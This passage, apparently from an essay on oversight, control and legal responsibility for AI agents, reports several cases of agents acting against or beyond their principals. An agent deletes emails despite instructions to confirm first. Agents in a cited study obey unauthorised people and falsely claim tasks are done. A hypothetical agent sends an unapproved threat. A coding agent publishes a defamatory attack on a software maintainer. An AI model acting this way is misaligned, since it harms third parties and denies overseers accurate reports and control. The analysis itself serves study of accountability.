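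Human supervision can still be useful despite these results. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who screened reports of child neglect with the help of a computer-generated risk score. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow those scores, although nobody had told them about the fault. It probably helped that they had other information about the families, since a supervisor who sees only the machine's output has nothing to compare it with.

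### Why checking each action isn't enough

AI agents make supervision harder because they take so many actions. Baum and colleagues use the example of a *secretary agent* that handles the email of a woman who leads a research group. It drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If it handles 40 items an hour and she needs a minute to check each one, she will spend 40 minutes of every hour checking, when she could use that time to answer many of the emails herself.

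Even if the research leader had time to approve every action, she could still miss the harm. Over a week, the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken or a request from an unknown sender. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students who want help with their work. The research leader cares a great deal about teaching and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she can't see it in any single refusal.

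The agent also forwards a confidential, unpublished manuscript when a correspondent has a reasonable interest in it. After half a dozen such emails, the manuscript has spread much further than she would have allowed. A monthly review might reveal this, but only after the manuscript has left her control.

In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's terms, checking single actions concerns proximal reasons, and the harm here comes from ignoring distal ones. Many human assistants also ignore distal reasons at first. But an assistant who has worked in a university knows that students matter, and the research leader can ask whether he understands why. Baum and colleagues think neither shared experience nor conversation is reliable enough with an AI agent. The research leader therefore has to state the distal reasons in advance, in a form the agent can follow.

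### Rules fixed beforehand and revised later

Baum and colleagues call their proposal *anticipatory oversight*. The research leader writes what they call a *normative agenda* before the agent starts work. It has four kinds of content, which might look like this for the secretary agent:

- *purposes*: keep correspondence moving, and put students first when requests conflict
- *limits on authority*: decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but never send unpublished work
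- *considerations for unclear cases*: confidentiality, the group's reputation and her duty to teach
- *conditions for asking her*: an unfamiliar kind of request, or more than two refusals to students in a week

The last item brings back supervision of individual actions, but only where it is most useful. Baum and colleagues don't want to replace such supervision entirely.

After the agent has worked for a while, she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. She may find that she never mentioned students because their importance seemed obvious. She may also find that the agent is right to decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but that the rule needs an exception for one who is a long-standing collaborator. No list of rules could cover every such case in advance, so Baum and colleagues want the agenda to contain the reasons behind the rules. Each round of work and inspection should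 improve the agenda.

Writing an agenda for an agent doesn't give a user control unless something makes the agent follow it. Summer Yue had told her agent to confirm before acting, and it deleted her emails anyway. Training can make an agent more inclined to follow instructions. Software can also block an action regardless of the agent's inclinations, for example by preventing it from attaching any file from a folder of unpublished papers. Such barriers are more dependable for simple limits, but they can't replace judgment about questions such as which student most needs a meeting.

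The arrangement has three requirements. The person overseeing the agent must be able to express reasons and exceptions in the agenda. She must be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda, including patterns across many actions, so a million correct but unreadable log entries would not be enough. Her revisions must also take effect quickly and reliably.

Current agents may not meet these requirements. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which researchers tried to make working agents fail. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some reported that they had finished a task when they had not. Such false reports are a serious problem for anyone who relies on them to check an agent's work. Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and can't yet support it, people should wait to use them.

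### Answerable without being at fault

Suppose the research leader wrote a sensible agenda and inspected the agent's work carefully, but it still exposed a confidential draft in a way that nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues think she must answer for this even though she did nothing wrong. They draw on Kiener's account of *strict moral answerability*, which separates owing people an explanation from deserving blame. The argument runs roughly as follows:

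1. Her role gives her a duty to guard against certain harms, including leaks of confidential work.
2. Writing and revising the agenda gave her an opportunity to take precautions against such harms.
3. Someone with that duty and that opportunity owes an answer to the people harmed, even if she could not have foreseen this particular leak.
4. So she owes the author of the draft an answer.

She could *justify* what happened by showing that the agenda was adequate and the agent did nothing wrong. She could *excuse* herself by admitting that the agenda had a gap but showing that she could not reasonably have known about it. If she can do neither, she may deserve blame.

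The philosopher David Shoemaker would reject the third step. He argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody can respond to a danger they can't foresee. Kiener replies that taking precautions beforehand is a way of responding to those reasons. Whether this works depends on how broadly we describe the harm. She could take precautions against leaks in general, but perhaps not against a leak by this route. If we describe the harm broadly enough, almost anyone with a role has had some opportunity to prevent almost anything that goes wrong in it.

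The reply is still plausible because being answerable commits a person to so little. An author whose draft has leaked can reasonably expect the person who deployed the agent to explain what happened, and that person can do so without accepting guilt. But an explanation does not compensate the author, and Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation.

The provider of the agent may have to answer too. Baum and colleagues link different failures to different people:

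| What went wrong | Secretary-agent example | Who must answer for the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda was inadequate | It never mentioned students | The research leader |
| Nobody inspected the work properly | She ignored readable logs for months | The research leader |
| The system could not represent the agenda | It treated "students first" as a word to search for | The provider |
| The agent did not follow the agenda | It sent a manuscript despite the ban | The provider |

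Even if a provider fails, the research leader still has to explain her own part. Baum and colleagues hold that both can be fully answerable for the same harm, since one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. Their account covers a single person who supervises one or more agents. They say it would need further work to cover agents that negotiate with one another, several people who share oversight, or a principal that is a company. Most commercial uses of AI agents involve at least one of these.

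### The illusion of control

A company could write an impressive agenda, hold monthly inspections and file every report without changing anything its agents do. The documents might make people trust a system that nobody controls. Baum and colleagues take this objection seriously and cite evidence that a human role in automated decisions can lend legitimacy to decisions the human did not really control. They reply that their requirements can't prevent this illusion of control but do make it easier to detect.

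One way to test the tracking condition is to change the agenda. If the research leader puts journalists before students, the agent should start offering more meetings to journalists. If its behaviour stays the same, the agenda has no influence on it, however well written it is. Someone could also test the research leader's inspection by planting a few harmful emails in the agent's record and seeing whether she notices them. Experiments on automation bias suggest that she would miss some, especially after months without problems. Anticipatory oversight gives her fewer things to check, but it doesn't remove this risk, because she is still supervising a machine that usually works.

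### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for some AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. An agent that only manages a researcher's email would probably fall outside it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

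- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that builds a system and the one that uses it.

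These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

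Article 14 requires that people be able to carry out the oversight tasks it lists, but it can't ensure that they will. For example, telling a radiologist about automation bias may not stop her from accepting a system's wrong suggestion. The article's emphasis on effective oversight is more demanding than the list, because a provider could meet every item on the list with a system that nobody supervises well.

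Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14. It works well for understanding and monitoring an agent, since a readable record of the agent's actions helps with both. It works less well for overriding and reversing those actions. For example, revising the agenda on Friday doesn't retrieve a manuscript that the agent sent on Tuesday. If an action can't be undone, the agent has to stop and ask beforehand, or software has to block it. Baum and colleagues include both safeguards in their proposal, but somebody still has to identify the irreversible actions in advance.

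## How laws define control

Article 14 describes what people overseeing an AI system must be able to do. Other laws make "control" itself the legal test, and they use the word in four senses. If a woman sits beside her nephew while he drives her car, he is *exercising* control because he is steering. She is *able* to control the car to some extent because she can reach the handbrake. She is *entitled* to decide where it goes because she owns it. If he is a learner and she is supervising him, she is also *obliged* to step in when he drives dangerously. A law that punished "the person in control" could apply to either of them, depending on the sense.

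### Asleep at the wheel of a parked car

In Florida, as in many US states, people commit the offence of driving under the influence if they are driving or in "actual physical control" of a vehicle while drunk. Despite the word "actual", people have this control under Florida's standard jury instructions if they are in or on the vehicle and capable of operating it, whether or not they are doing so. A drunk man who falls asleep in the driver's seat with the key in his pocket can therefore be guilty.

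Maryland's highest court read the same phrase more narrowly in *Atkinson v. State* (1993). Police had found Atkinson drunk and asleep in the driver's seat, with the key in the ignition and the engine off. The judges overturned his conviction because he might have been using the car only as shelter. They listed facts for courts to consider, such as whether the engine was running and whether the person was awake. Both readings let the police stop drunk people before they drive, but Florida's also discourages them from sleeping in the car.

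English law has a separate offence of being "in charge" of a vehicle while over the alcohol limit, with a defence for people who can show they were not likely to drive. Controlling a vehicle may not be enough to count as driving it. In *R v MacDonagh* (1974), a disqualified driver stood in the road and pushed his car with his shoulder, keeping one hand on the steering wheel. He controlled where it went, but the Court of Appeal held that he was not driving in the ordinary sense.

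### When the equipment controls the car

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines control as control of a vehicle's motion. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, not an individual, controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The Act defines "equipment" to include software and electronics outside the vehicle that interact with equipment inside it, so a car can be under its equipment's control even if some of the computing happens on a distant server.

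The Act calls the person in the driving seat of some of these cars the *user-in-charge*. Under section 46, this person is "in position to exercise control of" the vehicle but is not controlling it. The Act therefore separates being able to control a vehicle from actually controlling it, and each has its own legal consequences.

Suppose Sam is the user-in-charge when his car drives through a red light. He commits no offence, because he has immunity for the way the car is driven. But he still counts as the driver for other purposes, and the immunity doesn't cover his condition or qualifications, so he can be convicted if he is drunk or has no licence. If he climbs into the back seat, he still counts as the driver until somebody else takes over or the self-driving feature is switched off, but he no longer fits the definition of a user-in-charge, on which his immunity depends.

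The car may also issue a *transition demand*, telling Sam to take control within a set period. The Act requires the government to set rules designed to give him enough time to prepare and take over, unlike the worker who had two seconds to press a stop button and needed three. When the period ends, Sam loses his immunity, even if he has ignored the demand and the equipment is still steering. The law then treats him as the driver because he was obliged to take control, whether or not he has done so. He keeps his immunity, however, if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with his not taking over.

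Companies also have obligations, even if they are not steering the car. Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which is responsible for making sure the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. If a car travels with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator can be responsible for detecting problems and responding to them.

These provisions had not come into force by June 2026, so nobody could yet be a user-in-charge. They make clear to courts who was controlling an authorised car at a given moment, but they don't cover a system that still needs a driver's constant attention.

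### The verdict in Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot was such a system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design and inadequate warnings.

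McGee had a good deal of control in the sense of ability. He had one hand on the wheel and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that he alone had caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

The plaintiffs argued that, before the crash, Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers' attention better and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Autopilot switched off if a driver ignored its warnings to pay attention, but the driver could get it back by shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had lost Autopilot this way 23 times in three months, including once on the day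 of the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs thought that a longer wait before drivers could turn it back on would have prevented the collision.

In August 2025, the jury found both responsible. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, a total of $129 million. Tesla's share was 33% of this, or $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

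The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she thought the evidence more than supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September, the plaintiffs told the court that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the judges to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

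Business groups supporting the appeal argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that ordinary buyers would not expect a car to "retake control" from a driver who is steering and accelerating. They add that a car that braked for objects outside its lane might also brake for imaginary ones and cause a different crash. These are good objections to requiring automatic braking, but they apply less well to limiting where Autopilot works, because preventing Autopilot from switching on doesn't take control from the driver. The harder question with such limits is whether McGee would have driven more carefully without Autopilot.

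McGee could have braked at any moment during the journey, and Tesla could have changed the conditions in which he was driving before he set off. The jurors compared the two parties' failures to use these different powers, so their finding that Tesla bore 33% of the fault doesn't mean that it had a third of the control over the car.

### The right to direct someone's work

In agency law, a principal's control mainly means having the right to direct the agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that judges often follow, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. If an art collector sends a bidder to an auction, she is still the principal even if she never contacts him there, because she has the right to tell him to stop bidding.

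The control test for employment, which Yao applies to AI agents, requires a broader right, the right to direct how someone does the work. The employer doesn't have to exercise this right, or even be able to do the work. For example, a hospital can be a surgeon's employer even if its managers can't perform surgery.

The US Supreme Court applied the test in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989). A charity had asked the sculptor James Earl Reid for a Nativity scene with a homeless family in place of the Holy Family. Its members visited him while he worked and gave him directions about the figures. The Court accepted that they had directed enough of his work to get the sculpture they wanted, but it treated control over the details of the work as only one factor among several and held that he was an independent contractor. He was a skilled worker with his own tools and studio, the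 job lasted less than two months, and the charity had no right to assign him further projects.

California courts use a stricter test in many employment disputes. To show that a worker is not an employee, the hiring company must prove, among other things, that the worker is free from its control both under the contract and in fact. A delivery company fails this test if its contract lets drivers choose their own routes but its managers discipline drivers who do so.

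None of these rules makes software an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, since a program can't agree to act for anybody. Comparing an AI agent to a contractor can still help a court see who chose the means, but the comparison doesn't create the legal relationship.

### Deciding why and how to use personal data

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the *controller* of personal data is whoever "determines the purposes and means" of processing it, alone or jointly with others. A *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a dentist hires a company to send appointment reminders, the dentist is the controller because she decides to use her patients' phone numbers for this purpose. The company is the processor, even though it holds the numbers and sends every message.

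A controller doesn't need to operate the system or see the data. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German education company that had a Facebook page. Facebook collected data about the page's visitors and gave the company only anonymous statistics. The court held that both were controllers, partly because the company helped determine the processing by choosing the criteria for those statistics. It added that joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility.

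Whether someone is a controller depends mainly on whether they actually decide why and how personal data is used. If the company that sends the dentist's reminders starts using patients' numbers to advertise toothpaste, it has chosen its own purpose and becomes the controller for that use, even if its contract calls it a processor. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, also distinguishes essential means from technical details. The dentist must decide matters such as whose data to use and for how long, but can leave the choice of software to the company.

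A controller has obligations, such as responding when people ask to see their data. The dentist has these obligations because she decides what the data is used for, so she can't avoid them by making sure she has no way of looking inside the company's system.

### Control over software after sale

Product liability law once treated a manufacturer's control as ending when the product left the factory. This makes less sense for software, because its maker can change it while the customer is using it. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through another company, even if it never does. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability by ignoring a dangerous fault that an update would fix.

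A manufacturer's control can also cover what other companies add. If a fridge maker advertises a voice assistant as part of its fridge, the assistant is within the maker's control even though another firm supplies it. This doesn't apply if the fridge merely lets customers connect an assistant that the maker had nothing to do with. Internet access is also outside the maker's control, but a fridge that becomes dangerous whenever the connection fails could still be defective.

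The Directive treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, and their liability doesn't depend on fault. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. The company therefore can't avoid liability merely by arguing that unpredictable behaviour shows a lack of control.

Only natural persons can get compensation under the Directive, and it does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work. According to the European Parliament, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so claims about older products fall under the previous rules.

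### Control over what an AI system expresses

In US copyright law, who counts as the author of a work, if anyone, depends partly on control. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, even though a camera made the image, because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and light to carry out his own conception.

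The US Copyright Office has refused to treat people who write prompts for image generators the same way. In 2023, it considered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic by Kris Kashtanova with images from the AI system Midjourney. It registered the text and the arrangement of the images, but not the images themselves, because users can't predict what Midjourney will produce. Later that year, its Review Board considered an image Jason Allen had made with Midjourney after revising his prompts at least 624 times. The Board refused to register it unless he disclaimed the parts Midjourney had generated.

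Persistence like this may give someone control over whether they eventually get an image they like. A tourist who takes 624 photographs of a waterfall has similar control, and she is their author. The Office argues in its 2025 report on copyright and AI that choosing among results is different from controlling the *expression*, meaning the particular lines, colours and composition. In its view, prompts to the systems then available conveyed ideas, but the system determined how to express them. It thought people could still own what they added by editing or arranging the output.

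The distinction is sensible, but the boundary is hard to draw. The painter Jackson Pollock didn't know exactly where each drop would land, but the Office said that he chose the colours, layers and placement, and carried out these choices with his own movements. The difference between his control and that of a person using an AI image tool is one of degree, so better tools for directing an image could change the answer.

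In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the only author of a picture, so the judges did not have to decide how much human control is enough.

### One purchasing agent under all these laws

Suppose a hotel group operating in Europe and the United States has built a purchasing agent. The agent runs on a language model that another company, the model provider, hosts and updates. On Friday evening, Nora, the group's purchasing manager, tells the agent to buy pool chemicals for less than €5,000. She can use her phone to stop it.

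Over the weekend, the agent emails suppliers, keeps notes on their sales staff and places an order. It also writes an illustrated leaflet for the hotels' pool attendants. On Saturday, the provider installs a faulty update. The agent confuses two chemicals and orders the wrong one, which later burns a guest.

The driving laws don't apply to purchasing, but they can be used by analogy. Like the man asleep in the parked car, Nora is able to intervene. Under definitions like those in the *Automated Vehicles Act*, the agent would be controlling the purchase and Nora would only be in a position to control it. If the agent asked her to take over and gave her enough time, she might become obliged to act.

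The hotel group is Nora's employer because it has the right to direct how she does her job. It can't employ the agent, and the model provider is probably an independent contractor. But the group may still have to honor the order. Gervais and Nay point out that US statutes on electronic transactions allow "electronic agents" to form contracts without human review. They read the decision to deploy the system as the intent a contract requires, so the supplier would not have to prove that anyone was in control on Saturday night.

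The group is the GDPR controller for the notes on sales staff because it decided to collect contact details for purchasing. The provider is a processor, unless it uses the notes for its own purpose, such as training its next model. The burned guest might have a claim against the provider under the product liability Directive if the update made the model defective, since the provider kept the ability to change it. The group could also count as a manufacturer because it built the rest of the agent. It couldn't use the Directive to recover what it spent on the wrong chemical. Nora gave no instructions about the leaflet's words or pictures, so probably nobody controlled the expression in the sense US copyright law requires.

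| Law | Control over what | Who is "in control" | Main sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving law in Florida (by analogy) | Operation of the agent | Nora | Able |
| *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (by analogy) | The agent's actions | The software, until Nora has to take over | Exercising, then obliged |
| Employment law | How Nora does her work | The hotel group | Entitled |
| GDPR | Why and how the sales staff's data are used | The hotel group, and the provider for any purpose of its own | Exercising |
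| European Union product liability | The model after supply | The provider | Able |
| US copyright law | The leaflet's words and pictures | Probably nobody | Exercising |

### Confusion or a sensible fit?

The rows of the table don't contradict each other, because they concern different powers. The provider can have the power to update the model while the group has the power to decide why the agent collects contact details. Two laws would conflict only if they led to different conclusions about the same power at the same time, and even then there might be good reasons for their different thresholds.

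The definitions also differ because the laws have different purposes. Drink-driving laws are meant to prevent accidents, so it makes sense for them to cover people who could drive but haven't started. Copyright is meant to reward creative work, so someone who could have written a leaflet but didn't gets no copyright in it. A single definition would suit at least one of these purposes badly. Always requiring people to exercise control would force police to wait until the drunk man started driving, while always treating the ability as enough would make Nora the author of a leaflet she had never seen.

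Confusion arises when someone applies a finding under one law to a question under another. The provider might tell the guest's lawyer that it is only a processor acting on the hotel group's instructions. That would be relevant to a complaint about the sales staff's data, but it wouldn't rebut the claim that the provider released a faulty update. The hotel group would make the same mistake if it argued that it had no control over the purchase because it couldn't alter the model.

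A party that the law calls the controller may also lack practical power over the data. If a salesman asks the hotel group to delete his details, the group must respond even though the data sit on the provider's computers. To address this, the GDPR requires a contract under which the processor helps the controller meet such requests. Without the contract, the group might be unable to fulfil its obligation. A law that assigns control to a party for legal purposes therefore needs a way to ensure that the party can do what the law requires.

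The sense of control a law uses also affects how companies behave. If liability depends on exercising control, a company can reduce its exposure by supervising less. If liability depends on the ability to control, supervising less has no such benefit, but a company may give up the ability instead. For example, a software maker that can no longer update an old product may avoid some liability under the product liability Directive, which doesn't help people still using the product. An obligation is harder to avoid this way. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act*, Sam still has his duties if he climbs into the back seat.

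## Intent and control in combined human-AI systems

Legal definitions of control usually depend on which party holds a given power, but a person and an AI system often produce an action together. Suppose Ana's former landlord is keeping her €900 deposit, and she asks an AI agent to get it back. The agent drafts letters, and Ana corrects the dates and adds photographs of the clean flat. When the landlord doesn't answer, the agent sends him a message that Ana hasn't seen, threatening to report him to the tax office, and he pays the next day.

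Ana intended to recover the deposit, but it is less clear who intended the threat. Perhaps only Ana can have intentions here, because the agent is her instrument. Perhaps she and the agent each intended part of what happened. Or the intention might belong to the two of them as a unit, just as a decision to sue can belong to a company.

### The agent as a tool or an extension of the mind

If Ana had dictated the threat, it would have been hers whatever machine she used to write it. But she didn't dictate it, and a tool can't intend anything. So if the agent is only a tool, nobody intended the threat. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the message was so well suited to achieving Ana's goal.

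In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They compare Inga, who remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, with Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the address in a notebook. They argue that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this is necessary for belief.

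If a notebook can hold part of what Otto believes, an agent's plan file could hold part of what Ana intends. Suppose she and the agent agree on a series of letters, and she opens the file each morning to see what comes next. The plan is still hers even if she can't remember it. The threat is different because she never accepted it and had no chance to look it up before the agent sent it. Past acceptance seems necessary for intentions even if it isn't for beliefs. On Bratman's account, intending to do something involves having settled on doing it, and Ana couldn't have settled on sending a threat she had never considered.

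Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. A court doesn't have to settle this dispute, because if Ana read a plan in the file and adopted it, she intended to carry it out, whether the file was part of her mind or only a reminder.

### A supervisor and a subordinate

Sven Nyholm's "Attributing Agency to Automated Systems" (2018) supports the view that each party contributes something. Nyholm thinks an automated car has limited agency. It pursues goals within one domain, follows rules and defers to a person who can stop it or take over. The person and the car collaborate as supervisor and subordinate. Similarly, Chai and Railton describe current AI systems as mostly getting their end goals from people and having freedom only over subgoals and plans. In the deposit case, Ana supplied the aim, and the agent chose the threat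 as a means, in whatever sense it can choose.

Nyholm still looks for responsibility among the people involved. He asks who can start, stop or take over the car, whose preferences about driving style it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands roughly how it works. The answer can be a different person for each question. Ana could have stopped her agent, but its developer understood much better what it might do. And if Ana was at work when the agent sent the message, we learn little about what she controlled by calling her a supervisor.

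### Bratman's conditions for acting together

Two people can divide up a task without really doing it together. Bratman imagines two people who each intend that they go to New York together, but one of them plans to take the other there in the boot of his car. They have the same goal but incompatible plans for reaching it. Yao states Bratman's account of shared activity as five conditions, which Ana and her agent meet to different degrees.

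| Condition | What it requires | Ana and the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared intention | Each intends that they recover the deposit together | Disputed, since it depends on whether the agent can intend anything |
| Interlocking subplans | Each plans to reach the goal partly through what the other does | Met in behaviour for the letters, but not for the threat |
| Mutual responsiveness | Each adjusts to the other | Met in behaviour while they are exchanging drafts |
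| Persistence | Each keeps going as long as the other does | Often met within one task, less reliably across several |
| Common knowledge | Each knows all this, and knows that the other knows it | Disputed in general, and absent for the threat |

Yao denies that current AI systems can form a shared intention, make real commitments or take part in genuine common knowledge. In Yao's view, they create a "functional illusion" of shared activity, which leads people to trust them like competent colleagues. Yao cites only a 2004 article to support the denial, and it is much older than these language models. A functionalist could reply that a system that adjusts, persists and keeps track of what its partner knows might meet more of the conditions than Yao allows.

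Ana knew nothing about the threat, so it wasn't part of a plan she shared with anyone. The same would be true if a human assistant had sent it. An investigator can therefore use Bratman's conditions without taking a side on machine minds, by checking from Ana's side whether she knew of a step and whether it fitted her plan.

### The combined system as one agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a system is an agent if it has states that represent the world and states that motivate it, and can act on both. They argue that a well-organised group can meet this description, and that its attitudes can differ from those of most of its members.

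Suppose a lender's rules allow a panel of two people and an AI agent to approve a loan only if the applicant's income is sufficient and the documents are genuine.

| Member | Income sufficient? | Documents genuine? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| AI agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the two questions and applies its rule to the answers, it approves a loan that two of its three members would refuse. Only Priya favours approval, but the approval isn't simply hers, since she couldn't have produced it alone. List and Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group's attitudes aren't a simple sum of its members' attitudes. A sceptic can reply that the votes and the rule fully explain the result without a further agent.

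Unlike the panel, Ana and her agent have no procedure for reaching decisions. Saying that "the pair" intended the threat adds nothing to the facts about what each of them did, and it could hide the important fact that Ana didn't know. Even where a group agent exists, a court may not be able to hold it responsible. The panel, for example, has no legal status of its own, although the lender does.

### Yao's scheme for sorting cases

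Yao proposes using these relationships to decide liability in US tort law. The scheme classifies the step that caused the harm rather than the whole incident.

| Relationship | Example | Legal doctrine | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A calculator gives a wrong answer | Defective products and missing warnings | The manufacturer, if the tool is defective |
| Joint planning, with the person setting the goal | The Davos sponsorship | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, and perhaps a user who gave the agent blanket authority |
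| Joint planning, with the AI system giving advice | A doctor follows a program's diagnosis | Professional negligence and negligent misrepresentation | A professional who failed to check, or a developer whose system hid its uncertainty |
| Drift | A companion chatbot begins encouraging self-harm | "Frolic and detour" and strict product liability | The developer |

"Frolic and detour" comes from employment law. A delivery driver who briefly leaves her route to buy coffee has made a detour, and her employer is still liable if she hits someone. If she abandons her deliveries and drives to the seaside, she is on a frolic, and her employer is not liable. Yao considers an agent to be on a frolic when it replaces its user's goal with another.

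To classify a harmful step, a court would ask four questions of the agent's log:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary, for example by affecting a third party, without confirmation?

The tax threat was a means of recovering Ana's deposit, so it falls under joint planning, even though she never authorised it. It also affected a third party and could have legal consequences, so Yao would blame the developer for letting the agent send it without asking Ana.

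The comparison with employees is hard to reconcile with the comparison with contractors. An employer can escape liability when a worker goes on a frolic because the employer normally answers for the worker. But a user who resembles a contractor's client never had that liability. In practice, the difference matters mainly for users who gave an agent too much freedom. They can share the blame for a badly executed task, whereas in Yao's account drift releases them completely. This seems too generous to a user who saw an agent drifting and did nothing.

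Yao also proposes a duty of care for developers, the "Reasonable Agent" standard, which requires four features. An agent must describe any high-risk act and get confirmation before doing it. It must show its sources and uncertainty when it gives advice. It must check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal. Whoever controls the agent's records must keep logs that reveal any tampering. If the logs are missing or incomplete, a court could infer that they would have harmed that party's case.

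If a user made an informed choice to switch to an autonomous mode, that would count against her later. But her choice wouldn't excuse every design, since permission to "send replies autonomously" doesn't cover inventing damaging claims about a stranger.

An advantage of the standard is that a court can check whether a product has these features without judging how its model reasons. It is harder to know whether the features would help. Yao accepts that people might get used to confirmation requests and approve them without reading, and experiments on automation bias suggest this is likely. If Ana approved forty harmless letters in a row, she might approve the threat as well, and her approval would be on record even though she had hardly more control than she would without these features.

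### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

The personal attack that a coding agent published in February 2026 is a harder case. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free charting library. Willison (2026) reports that an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small performance improvement, which Shambaugh rejected. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. It later published an apology.

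The person running the agent came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he said he had wanted to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He mostly sent it short messages such as "Respond how you want", and said he had not started the post or read it before it appeared. He said that when the agent reported negative feedback, he told it to act more professionally. He left it running for six days after the post went online.

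If this is true, he did not intend the post. Shambaugh believes him, but Willison points out that anyone could easily prompt such an agent to write an attack while staying in full control of what the agent does.

Yao's first, third and fourth questions are fairly easy to answer. The operator had set a goal, the agent was allowed to blog, and nobody had confirmed the post, which could damage someone's reputation. The classification depends on whether the log connects the post to the operator's goal. If the agent wrote the post to pressure Shambaugh into accepting the code, the post was an unauthorised means to that goal. If the agent had given up on the code and wanted only to retaliate, it had drifted from the goal. Yao leans towards classifying the writing of the post as drift, and treats its publication as a design failure within a delegated task.

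The agent's personality file weakens the case for drift. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down and to "call things out". An employer who gave an assistant these instructions would struggle to argue that a public quarrel fell outside the job. But the file also included the line "Don't be an asshole", and it did not mention attacking people who reject code. The file is much better evidence of the operator's carelessness than of an intent to harm Shambaugh. The agent was also invited to revise the file, so an investigator would need the file's history to know which lines the operator wrote.

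The operator's control is clearer than his intent. He could have stopped the agent at any time, and once he knew about the post, he had a specific reason to. Leaving it running after that could make him responsible for what the agent did next, but it doesn't show that he intended the attack when the agent wrote it.

He also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, which would make an investigation harder. Yao's rule about missing logs is aimed mainly at developers, but here it would count against the operator if he didn't keep a full record himself.

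### False citations in Mata v. Avianca

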